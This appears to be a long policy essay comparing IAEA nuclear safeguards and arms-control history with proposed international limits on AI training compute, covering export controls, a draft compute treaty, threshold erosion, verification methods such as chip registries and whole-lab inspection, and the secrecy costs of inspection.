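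Enforcing the controls can still evidently change behaviour within weeks, at least among companies that need American suppliers and lenders. After the November rule, according to Nanos and colleagues, data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put related loans on hold. They also point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Many of the leaks so far have come through gaps that Washington left open, which are easier to fix than a physical obstacle to control. But the chip controls, unlike the Nuclear Suppliers Group, depend mostly on one government, which loosened and tightened them within eleven months.

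China's own chip production limits what export controls can do in the longer term. Analysts expect domestic designs to supply 90% of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) names those two companies as the leaders. Market share doesn't measure how much computing China has, though, since domestic firms can take 90% of a market simply because the foreign competitor has been shut out. Memory remains the bottleneck. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that as of late November no Chinese maker was producing high-bandwidth memory in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own memory from a source it did not name. Horowitz and Kahn call the present concentration of the supply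 chain temporary, and they are very likely right, but nobody has shown whether it will last three years or fifteen.

### A treaty limit on training runs

Export controls decide who gets chips. A limit on training runs would decide what anyone may do with them, including the countries that make them. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to write such a limit as a treaty, with the United States and China as its first governing members. It sorts training runs by the number of operations they use:

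| Training run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | Advance report, then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Forbidden, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical technology |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10<sup>23</sup> | Forbidden |

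Inspectors can't count operations in a building they don't know about, so the draft also covers hardware. Any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to register the location, type and quantity of chips in every such cluster, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Existing AI models could stay in use.

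Sixteen H100s running at a realistic but optimistic rate would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, where training is forbidden. An owner just under the chip threshold could therefore enter the monitored band undetected much more easily than the forbidden one. The draft sets the threshold as low as seemed practicable, because clusters get steadily harder to find as they get smaller.

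Linking many small clusters over the internet would evade the hardware rule. The draft counts machines as one cluster if the connections between them exceed 25 gigabits a second, or if their owners join them to work on a single task. Slower links would be much harder to notice. Researchers trained a model called GPT-JT in 2022 on scattered processors over slow connections, according to CyberScoop, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that leading companies still publish better methods for this kind of training. Barnett, who also works at MIRI and co-wrote the draft, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to watch for the traffic, though a competent adversary could probably disguise it.

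### How a fixed threshold wears away

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) mentions 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a figure that regulators often propose for a first ceiling. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, ten thousand chips perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> a second and reach 10<sup>25</sup> in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

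Suppose that training methods become three times as efficient each year. Two years later, a developer can reach the same capability with a ninth of the compute, about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The original 10,000 chips would finish in just over three days, and about 1,100 chips would finish in 29. A ceiling still set at 10<sup>25</sup> would allow models that would have needed nine times the intended limit at the start. In general, if efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, the compute needed after *t* years is the original amount divided by *r<sup>t</sup>*.

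The estimates of *r* vary a great deal. Scher and colleagues use the older figure of 3. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats 3 as conservative and cites newer work that found about 6. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, and Barnett reports estimates from 3 to 60. One way to measure the rate, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses as a check, is to find later models that match an earlier one's estimated capability with less training compute. Applied to the example, these rates give very different futures:

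| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed for the same 29-day run after two years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2,500 | 9.3 |
| 3 times | 1,100 | 5.9 |
| 6 times | 280 | 3.6 |
| 60 times | 3 | 1.6 |

If the cluster shrinks by a factor of three each year, within two years it goes from a size that intelligence services could probably find to one that Scher and colleagues are unsure the services could find. In about six years it falls below the smallest size that their treaty would register. Nuclear inspectors have never faced a comparable change, which would be like the significant quantity of plutonium falling from 8 kilograms to less than 1 in two years.

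Algorithmic progress may not come at a steady yearly rate, however. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Both help more as training runs grow, so part of what looks like steady invention results from using more compute. This would help a treaty somewhat, because someone training in secret on a small cluster would gain less than the headline rate suggests, and a cap on large runs would itself slow the gains. But a treaty would also have to cope with sudden jumps in progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

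The proposed ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is a little below the 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer in December 2026 would get from 10<sup>24</sup> operations roughly what took more than 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> in August 2025. That gain has already erased the margin between the ceiling and DeepSeek-V3, before any government has signed.

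Governments could lower the ceiling as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower it whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before, and they note that the European Commission can already update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full parliamentary vote. In the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could refuse if its own companies had the most to lose. Even with a lower ceiling, inspectors would still have to find ever smaller clusters, eventually including computers in people's homes, which Scher and colleagues say governments should not monitor even if they could.

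For this reason the draft also restricts research that makes general AI more efficient, which makes a permanent compute limit a much larger undertaking than counting chips. The drafters concede that banning research is normally a bad idea but argue that it is the only way to keep the thresholds meaningful. Barnett thinks that governments would need some restriction of this kind to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. The United States already restricts the publication of some nuclear research, and the drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the AI research they want to restrict. But nuclear weapon secrets have little civil use, while every AI company could profit from a cheaper way to train a model. If AI systems can do the research themselves, as Barnett warns, tracking human researchers will achieve much less.

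### After the training run

Even a well-enforced limit on training leaves four problems that nuclear control never had. The first is that model weights can be copied without anything going missing, whereas nuclear accounting relies on stolen material leaving a measurable shortfall. Developers routinely save many versions of the weights on different machines during training, so even an honest company could not prove to a foreign government that it had deleted them all. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. Disarmament, meaning giving up an existing model, is therefore nearly impossible to verify.

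Some developers also give the weights away. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations as of mid-2025, and many of their developers had published the weights. The draft would not recall these models, but its limit on further training would stop anyone from changing them much. This is sensible if the models now in circulation are not catastrophically dangerous, which both MIRI papers assume. If developers publish a dangerous model before a treaty takes effect, a limit on training will not help. A separate rule on publication would have drawbacks. Huang told senators that open models help researchers examine AI and improve its safety.

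A rival can also learn from a model without possessing it. In distillation, a developer asks a leading model a very large number of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers, which passes on part of the capability for far less compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their limits on using their models' outputs for distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026). Such terms bind customers who identify themselves honestly. The NPT's drafters could promise civil benefits without this worry, because a country that buys electricity from its neighbour's reactor learns nothing about building one.

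A model's capabilities can also improve after the main training run. Developers add skills in shorter rounds of training, which the MIRI draft covers. They also let a finished model work for longer on each problem, which the draft does not cover because the model's weights don't change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this second method improves capabilities without the traditional reliance on more training compute and data. Two models with identical training records could therefore differ considerably in what they can do. Barnett replies that running a model for long enough to make it dangerous may take a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring. That may hold for some dangers, but he offers it only as a possibility, and falling costs would weaken the argument each year.

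Defenders of compute limits mostly accept these points and conclude that governments have to act before a dangerous model is trained, while it still depends on a large, expensive set of chips in one place. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing resources, told CyberScoop in 2023 that controlling compute was far from ideal but the best form of governance available. In the same article, Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, said that nuclear controls also began very weak and improved over time, and that only nine states have the bomb. The analogy is fair but limited, because nuclear inspectors had decades to improve while the amount of plutonium in a bomb hardly changed.

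Delay still has value. Even Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls give governments time, though they ask what governments would do with it. One option is to develop chips that report how they are being used, so that inspectors would depend less on finding every cluster. Scher and colleagues think versions that could withstand a hostile government need another two to five years of work. They also estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years. The US pause would end well before the chips were ready, and the joint pause would be long enough only on the most optimistic schedule.

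## What nuclear inspectors check, and what AI inspectors could check

Limits on chips or training runs do little unless outsiders can check that everyone complies. The IAEA has been checking uranium and plutonium since the early 1960s, mostly by counting, weighing and comparing records.

### Safeguards at one plant

The IAEA's *New Video* shows an inspector at a plant in the Netherlands that enriches uranium for power stations. The plant raises the share of uranium-235 from 0.71% to at most 6%, while weapons-grade uranium contains more than 85%. The uranium arrives in steel cylinders, some weighing about 14 tonnes when full. Long series of centrifuges, called cascades, separate it into a small stream of enriched uranium and a much larger stream of depleted uranium. A government could break its promises by sending declared uranium to a secret plant, or by using these centrifuges to enrich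 uranium further than it has declared.

Safeguards begin with the state's declaration. A government must tell the IAEA about a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, and later supply the layout and the expected flow of material. Inspectors compare the building with the plans during construction and afterwards. These checks help prevent designs that make cheating easy to hide, and they let the agency plan its inspections from accurate information, according to Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023).

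The operator then keeps accounts, as a warehouse does. Opening stock plus receipts minus shipments gives the amount that should be in the plant. At stocktaking, the operator measures the actual amount, and the difference is called "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because instruments are imprecise and some uranium sticks to the pipes.

These errors matter more as plants get bigger. A plant that takes in 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium a year receives about 7.1 tonnes of uranium-235. The IAEA expects an enrichment plant's accounts to balance to within about 0.2%, which here is 14 kilograms. For low-enriched uranium, a significant quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, so a loss of that size would stand out. At a plant taking in 6,000 tonnes, 0.2% comes to 85 kilograms. A whole significant quantity could then go missing without exceeding the expected error, so accounting alone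 cannot show that no uranium has been diverted from a large plant.

Inspectors also don't have time to measure everything precisely. According to Baker, they make quick, rough measurements of many containers, which would reveal a large amount missing from a few containers, and precise measurements of a random sample, which would reveal small amounts missing from many containers. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detection. If an operator has falsified 5 containers out of 100, an inspector who checks 37 at random has a 91% chance of picking at least one of the five.

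Seals and cameras save inspectors from repeating measurements. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Uranium Enrichment Safeguards* describes how seals on cylinders, storage rooms and the IAEA's own instruments provide "continuity of knowledge" between visits. If an inspector measured a cylinder in March and its seal is intact in September, nobody needs to measure it again.

None of this would reveal centrifuges enriching undeclared uranium, so inspectors visit the cascade halls at short notice and wipe surfaces with cloths. Enrichment plants leak microscopic uranium particles, and a laboratory can measure the isotopes in them. If the state had declared enrichment to 6% and the particles were enriched to 60%, it would have to explain the difference. Cleaning away every particle is very hard, so swipe samples can expose work that finished long before the inspectors arrived.

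### How quickly inspectors have to notice

The standard safeguards agreement sets the objective of "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities, in a passage that the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes. To decide what counts as timely, the IAEA starts from the conversion time: how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. It assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary sets detection goals that roughly match these times:

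| Material | Time to make the metal parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

Inspection intervals are least well matched to the time needed to make weapon parts when the material is most dangerous. A state that seized plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have finished the parts almost three weeks before the next one was due. Baker also reports that critics consider the agency's inspection goals out of date, because modern centrifuges enrich uranium much faster than those in use when the agency set the goals.

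An AI limit needs a similar calculation. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a data centre with 10,000 chips could reach the MIRI draft's training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about three days. One with 100,000 chips could do so in seven hours. Monthly inspections would come much too late. If the limit were 10<sup>26</sup>, the smaller data centre would need more than nine months, and monthly inspections would be frequent enough. A low limit protects better against gradual progress in training methods, but it requires almost continuous monitoring. AI inspectors would also lack the delay that conversion gives nuclear inspectors, because a developer can copy a finished model and start using it almost at once.

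### Looking for undeclared sites

The checks described so far depend on inspectors knowing where the plant is. After the Gulf War of 1991, governments learned that Iraq had come close to making a bomb through a secret programme, partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors regularly visited. The standard agreement gave the IAEA little power to look for undeclared sites. According to Baker, experts think the agreement's negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report such sites, and thought far-reaching inspections were politically unacceptable.

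In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that states may choose to sign. Those that sign must report activities that involve no nuclear material, such as manufacturing centrifuges. Inspectors can visit the reported places at 24 hours' notice and can ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country. They used this access in Iran in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites, as the IAEA's director general told its board.

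The agency still has to learn where to look. Baker finds that tips from intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable, because the IAEA has no comprehensive method of its own for finding secret sites. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) reports that Iranian whistleblowers revealed the country's earlier secret programme. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 locations. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* (Nuclear Engineering International) reports that for 31 states with the standard agreement but no Additional Protocol in force, the agency could vouch only for the material they had declared.

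Nuclear inspections have a mixed record. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant inspected under the standard agreement. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities instead, and the IAEA failed to detect them under that agreement alone. Baker knows of no major failure where the Additional Protocol was in force, but very few states have tested it. Negotiators of an AI agreement should expect the same pattern. If inspectors monitor known data centres well, a government that wants to cheat will probably build a secret one.

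### Which of the IAEA's tools suit AI

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the agency's safeguards department uses to evaluate states. Some handle information that states report, some handle what inspectors collect, and the rest draw on other material, such as news reports and tips about other countries. For each tool, Krawec looked for one counterpart in model development and another in compute. She then assessed feasibility by asking how technically complex the tool would be, whether it would need several governments to cooperate, who would be willing and able to adopt it, and whether it could start within a year. She takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

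Many of the 24 depend on measuring nuclear material, but the ones she considers most usable in the near term do not. She discusses three examples in detail.

She rates an AI version of the IAEA's database of open-source information as highly feasible. The agency's software searches twice a day for news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activities. It tags each item by country and facility, and analysts confirm or discard the item. An AI version could collect model releases, patents and chip shipping data. Independent researchers could build one without the consent of any government or company.

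Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some states give the IAEA extra trade data or report more often than required. AI companies similarly publish system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities, risks and test results. They could add records of misuse, the results of attempts to break their safeguards, and notices of outside audits. Krawec thinks the threat of legislation might persuade them to do so, but they would still choose what to disclose.

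A nuclear plant has to list all its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location. A data centre could similarly be required to submit a confidential list of its chips, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec calls the idea conceptually sound but gives it a low rating and sees little chance of it soon, because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

These ratings measure how easily someone could adopt each tool now. Ranking the tools by how much they would prove would almost reverse the order. A public database can reveal contradictions, but it won't contain what a company or government has kept secret. The inventory, which she rates lowest, corresponds to the accounts that nuclear safeguards rely on. It lacks a legal authority, which governments could create. The study is more useful for deciding what researchers should build next year than for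 judging whether a treaty could be verified.

### From Baker's 2023 paper to later technical work

Baker had asked the treaty question three years earlier, in research he did mainly as a contractor for OpenAI. He studied how governments verified compliance with nonproliferation treaties, with American and Soviet (later Russian) limits on missiles and warheads, and with bans on nuclear tests. He then listed the objections that a treaty on very large training runs would probably meet, and asked whether states had accepted something as bad or worse in the nuclear case. One objection concerned the location of sensitive sites, and Washington and Moscow had told each other where their nuclear bases were. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators had overcome.

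The preparation he had in mind would require engineers to develop affordable ways of checking chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and governments to set up a limited inspection system that they could extend later. The IAEA grew this way, starting with research reactors in the 1960s. The superpowers similarly let inspectors count medium-range missiles before opening their long-range forces to inspection.

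Baker compares the difficulties one at a time, so an agreement that faced all of them together could fail even if nuclear treaties had survived each one separately. But his comparison does rebut the objection that inspections would cost too much. He puts the IAEA's verification budget for 2022 at about $150 million. At 2025 prices, the chips in a single cluster of 30,000 would cost more than six times that.

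In 2025 he returned to the subject with researchers from RAND and elsewhere. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapted a framework from the IAEA and divided the task into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

- The declared models and their outputs came from the declared data, code and training.
- Those models have the properties that the rules require, for instance on safety tests.
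- The known data centres did nothing else on a large scale.
- Nobody has a large hidden data centre, or a hidden collection of chips that adds up to one.

A cheater will target whichever claim is easiest to fake, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest part. The proposed remedy is redundancy, with six largely separate layers of evidence that range from security features inside chips to interviews with staff. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly predicts that several layers of institutions will work better than a single agency.

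All this applies to rules on large data centres. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, considers international agreements on AI verifiable in many cases but sees severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of mobile AI devices such as weapons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training compute as a stand-in for rules about safety itself, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write such rules.

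### Chip registries

A chip registry could confirm that AI chips are where their owners say they are and that none is missing. It is the closest counterpart to nuclear accounting, and it would be more exact because inspectors can count chips but can measure uranium, a bulk material, only approximately. A correct count of 10,000 chips would leave no margin of error that could hide the loss of a few hundred.

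Nuclear and missile inspectors have already worked out most of the procedures AI inspectors would need. The IAEA compares the sender's report of each shipment with the receiver's. If servers were nuclear material, it would have had to investigate a mismatch like the one between Taiwanese and Chinese customs figures. Under the missile treaties, inspectors checked serial numbers. The two superpowers also posted 30 monitors at each of three missile assembly sites, who lived nearby and checked large objects leaving the gates. Similar monitors at the few factories that make advanced AI chips could record every chip as it left.

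Manufacturers have sales records and the US government has export licences, but no international body collects or compares them. The main gap is an initial count of existing chips, since companies have already sold millions and smugglers have moved some of them. The IAEA faced this problem in North Korea, where its first inspections showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it declared. Those inspectors had physical evidence to work from, but a chip missing from the records leaves none, so Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain tracking and compulsory reporting with police and intelligence work. Engineers have also yet to develop identifying marks that a hostile government could not copy or move to another chip.

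### Satellites and power data

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts methods by what they require of the suspected country: little or no access, its permission to enter, or special rules about hardware. Satellites need no access, and outsiders can often estimate a data centre's electricity use from the size of its substations and cooling equipment. These methods could provide evidence that no large undeclared data centre exists and that a declared one is about the size its owner says.

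Governments already have the satellites to photograph data centres, but may be less able to interpret the images. Krawec's recommendation for research on how well optical, radar and thermal images reveal a data centre's operations suggests this. Even perfect images would not distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one, or from running a model for customers. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers of verification for this kind of reason.

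Power meters inside the building can do more, but inspectors need the owner's permission to use them. Inspectors would measure how much power the chips used, calculate how much computing that power could have supported, and compare the total with the work the owner declared. An unexplained surplus would be the equivalent of material unaccounted for, and it raises the same problem of scale. If the estimate for a data centre of 10,000 chips is accurate to 5%, the uncertainty equals the work of 500 chips, or about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations over a year. That is six times the ceiling in the MIRI draft but only 6% of a ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup>. Power meters could therefore help enforce a generous limit but not a strict one. As of July 2025, researchers still had to design suitable sensors and learn to predict how much power a given AI task should use.

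### Records of what the chips did

Inspectors could check usage records to confirm that a data centre trained the models it declared, with the data and code it declared. Developers already log the jobs they run so that they can track compute and repeat experiments. But the party under inspection writes these logs, so it could falsify them.

Inspectors could test a developer's account of a training run by repeating part of the training. An inspector would randomly choose two consecutive copies of the weights saved during training, continue training the earlier one on the data the developer says came next, and check whether the result matches the later one. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for containers of uranium. If a developer has falsified 1% of the intervals between saved copies, an inspector who repeats 230 of them has a 90% chance of finding a false one. In a run with 10,000 intervals,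 that would take 2.3% of the original compute.

A successful test shows that the declared work took place, but it doesn't rule out other work on the same chips. To check for that, inspectors need the power measurements or a network tap, which intercepts the data passing between chips so that it can be compared with the declaration. Baker and colleagues say that some versions of both could be added to existing machines, but that the strongest network taps would need redesigned equipment.

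Repeating a calculation can give slightly different numbers even when nobody has cheated, because thousands of chips do not always add in the same order. Inspectors still have to decide how close a match must be. They also still need tests that detect data or code designed to pass a partial check, and computers that both sides trust to repeat the work. A developer could probably try the basic procedure on its own records now, but a hostile government would have far more reason to deceive inspectors.

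### Chips that report on themselves

A chip can also produce signed evidence of its own activity, which engineers call attestation. When the machine starts, the chip checks that its software is an approved version, then logs what it runs. It signs the log with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and anyone with the matching public key can tell whether the log has been altered.

In principle this gives the most exact evidence of any method here, because it could identify the program a particular chip ran without relying on estimates from power use. It might even work for small clusters. Cloud companies already widely use some of the components to protect customers' data from intruders.

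Treaty verification is much harder, because the chip's owner may be trying to deceive the inspector and has physical access to the chip. Chinese inspectors would also have to trust that the designers of an American chip left no hidden way to falsify a report or spy on the user. Baker and colleagues want open, heavily tested designs, and methods for scanning a finished chip to confirm that it matches its design. In 2025 they expected that a determined party could get around both the built-in features and the attached devices until research had advanced considerably. In August 2026, advocates of a slowdown still conceded that such technology was not robust.

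### Inspectors inside the company

That concession comes from Choussat and Khoja, who argue that governments do not need to wait. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026), they propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside leading AI companies in each other's countries. The inspectors would see the premises and data centres, question staff, and have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. AI systems could search this material and pass suspicious items to a human.

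Whole-lab inspection could confirm claims that counting chips or operations cannot. Inspectors could check that a company was not letting AI systems do unsupervised research on better AI by examining the jobs that used the most compute and asking what they were for. They could also see which skills the later rounds of training were meant to improve, and measure how much more capable the model became. These checks would detect some of the progress that a limit on the main training run misses.

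Most of the equipment already exists. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to collect training data, and save their experiment logs. But no rivals have tried the system on each other. Choussat and Khoja compare it with the inspections that counted warheads at American and Russian bases. Both sides can agree on a warhead count, but whether an experiment was safety research or a forbidden attempt to improve capability is often a matter of judgement, and two governments could read the same log differently.

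*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises the related objection that verifying an AI system's capabilities requires an inspector as capable as the system, whereas a nuclear inspector can count centrifuges without being able to build one. This claim is too strong for tests with a clear result, since an inspector does not have to be a hacker to see that a model broke into a protected computer. It is more convincing when a test finds nothing, because a more capable inspector might have found an ability that this one missed.

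Relying on a company's logs is another weakness. IAEA inspectors seal their own cameras and test their instruments against known materials, so they don't have to trust the operator's equipment. Whole-lab inspectors would begin with the company's own monitoring systems, and perhaps its own AI agents. If someone kept a project off those systems or deleted the records, inspectors would have no trace comparable to a uranium particle to find. The best substitute is information from employees. Large projects involve many of them, and governments could protect those who report a violation or let inspectors interview staff. Baker and colleagues consider these measures simple and nearly ready, though their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

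To find hidden projects outside the inspected companies, Choussat and Khoja rely on chip sales records, which they would compare with declared compute and then with satellite images and electricity data. This part of their proposal still needs a chip registry, so "ready" is too confident a description of the whole. Their narrower claim, that inspectors could begin useful work at known companies without new chips, is persuasive. Even there, either government might refuse to let a rival's officials read so much.

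### Each safeguard and its nearest AI counterpart

| IAEA safeguard | Nearest AI counterpart | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of plants and their design | Declaration of data centres, their layout and equipment | Closely, once a body has authority to require it |
| Accounts of material in and out | Chip registry | Closely for new chips, poorly for those already sold. No counterpart for model weights, which anyone holding them can copy |
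| Precise measurement of a random sample | Repeating randomly chosen parts of a training run | The same statistics, but the tests against deception are still research |
| Seals and cameras between visits | Power meters, network taps and signed records from chips | Partly. The components exist, but not in a form that would withstand a hostile government |
| Swipe samples for traces of past work | None | Deleted records leave no residue. Staff testimony is the nearest substitute |
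| Detection goals based on conversion time | Checks more frequent than the time needed to reach the compute ceiling | Inspectors can calculate the interval, but it may be only hours |
| Additional Protocol access to undeclared sites | Short-notice inspection of suspected data centres | Closely, if satellites, power data or informants reveal where to look |
| Analysis of public information | Public database of AI developments | Closely, and researchers could build it now |
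| None: the IAEA tracks material and its use, not a company's whole research programme | Whole-lab inspection | Feasible at known companies, but untried between rivals |

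## Why checking compliance also exposes secrets

Whole-lab inspection would let a rival government's officials read a company's messages and experiment logs. Even a power meter would show them how busy a data centre is, and when. According to *The technology of verification*, published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, governments verify arms agreements with the same instruments they use to gather intelligence. A government may therefore have good reasons to keep inspectors out even if it is complying with an agreement.

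### Too little access or too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) conclude that states often refuse to admit enough inspectors to verify an arms agreement because the inspectors would also learn things that would help an enemy defeat them. This helps explain why rivals seldom agree to limits, even though limits could often preserve the same balance of power for less money than an arms race. Fear of cheating is the usual explanation, but it is incomplete because a state could dispel that fear by admitting enough inspectors.

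Their model has two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other tries to detect it. Secret arming does not pay if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the probability that the other state detects an attempt in a given period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, and k is the cost of the attempt. G is what the cheater gains by succeeding, compared with what it would get if caught. S is the value the agreement creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and therefore the most the cheater could lose. The discount factor δ, slightly below 1, makes future gains and losses count for less. The faster a state could arm, or the more it would gain, the higher the minimum τ has to be.

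Admitting inspectors raises τ, but it also gives the inspecting state information that would help it in a conflict. Beyond some level of access, that state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement, so there is a maximum level of access. If the minimum is higher than this maximum, no level of access will satisfy both states, even though both would gain from an agreement. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states in the model could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

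Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several arms races. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the yard. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain refused. The Admiralty feared inspections would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and ministers worried that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

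In the 1990s Iraq obstructed UN inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office that had concealed those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while Washington was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman prove that a state without an agreement in their model keeps inspectors out to protect its military position. It gains nothing by hiding its arming, because its rival already expects it to arm. So a refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of cheating than it looks.

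The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that negotiators can sometimes design inspections that expose fewer secrets. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. Under the narrower final terms, a sensor at a Soviet missile plant would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also decided by then that their generals' objections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting military power. Officials who say that inspections would endanger national security may be mistaken or protecting themselves.

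### Missile silos, biotechnology and data centres

How much an inspection reveals depends partly on the technology. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies two variables from work by Vaynman and Volpe to AI. Distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a forbidden activity from a permitted one, determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, determines how much else inspectors will see.

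| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Effect on inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | High: large, fixed and unlike anything civilian | Low: they have one purpose | Satellites can do most of the work |
| Uranium enrichment | Low: the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material | Low: the plant has few other uses | Inspectors need close access, and states can afford to give it |
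| Biotechnology | Low: a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon | High: medicine, food and industry all use it | Inspectors need close access, which exposes trade secrets |
| AI data centres | High for the building, low for the work inside | High: one cluster can serve customers, researchers, spies and the armed forces | Outsiders can find the site, but checking its use exposes other work |

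The second row helps explain why the IAEA's system works. An inspector at the Dutch enrichment plant needs detailed access but learns almost nothing about the Dutch navy or Dutch banks. Biotechnology is not isolated from other military and commercial activity in this way, and the treaty banning biological weapons still has no standing inspection system. Daley notes that disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls also contributed to the lack of one.

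On this problem, Daley places AI data centres between missile silos and biotechnology. Inspectors checking whether a training run stayed below a limit might ask how many chips the owner has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading company organises its most valuable process. Rules on where chips are located therefore raise fewer problems than rules on what they do. Governments could reduce the exposure by moving military and intelligence work into separate data centres, but inspectors would have to stay out of those centres, and a forbidden training run could take place there.

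### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. To enforce a ban on all tests, the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. In 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year after the United States suggested 20, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. It withdrew the offer in 1961, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". After the Cuban missile crisis, Nikita Khrushchev again offered two or three. Kennedy (1963), in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the United States had already lowered its request from 12–20 inspections to 8–10. By April 1963 the United States was asking for seven.

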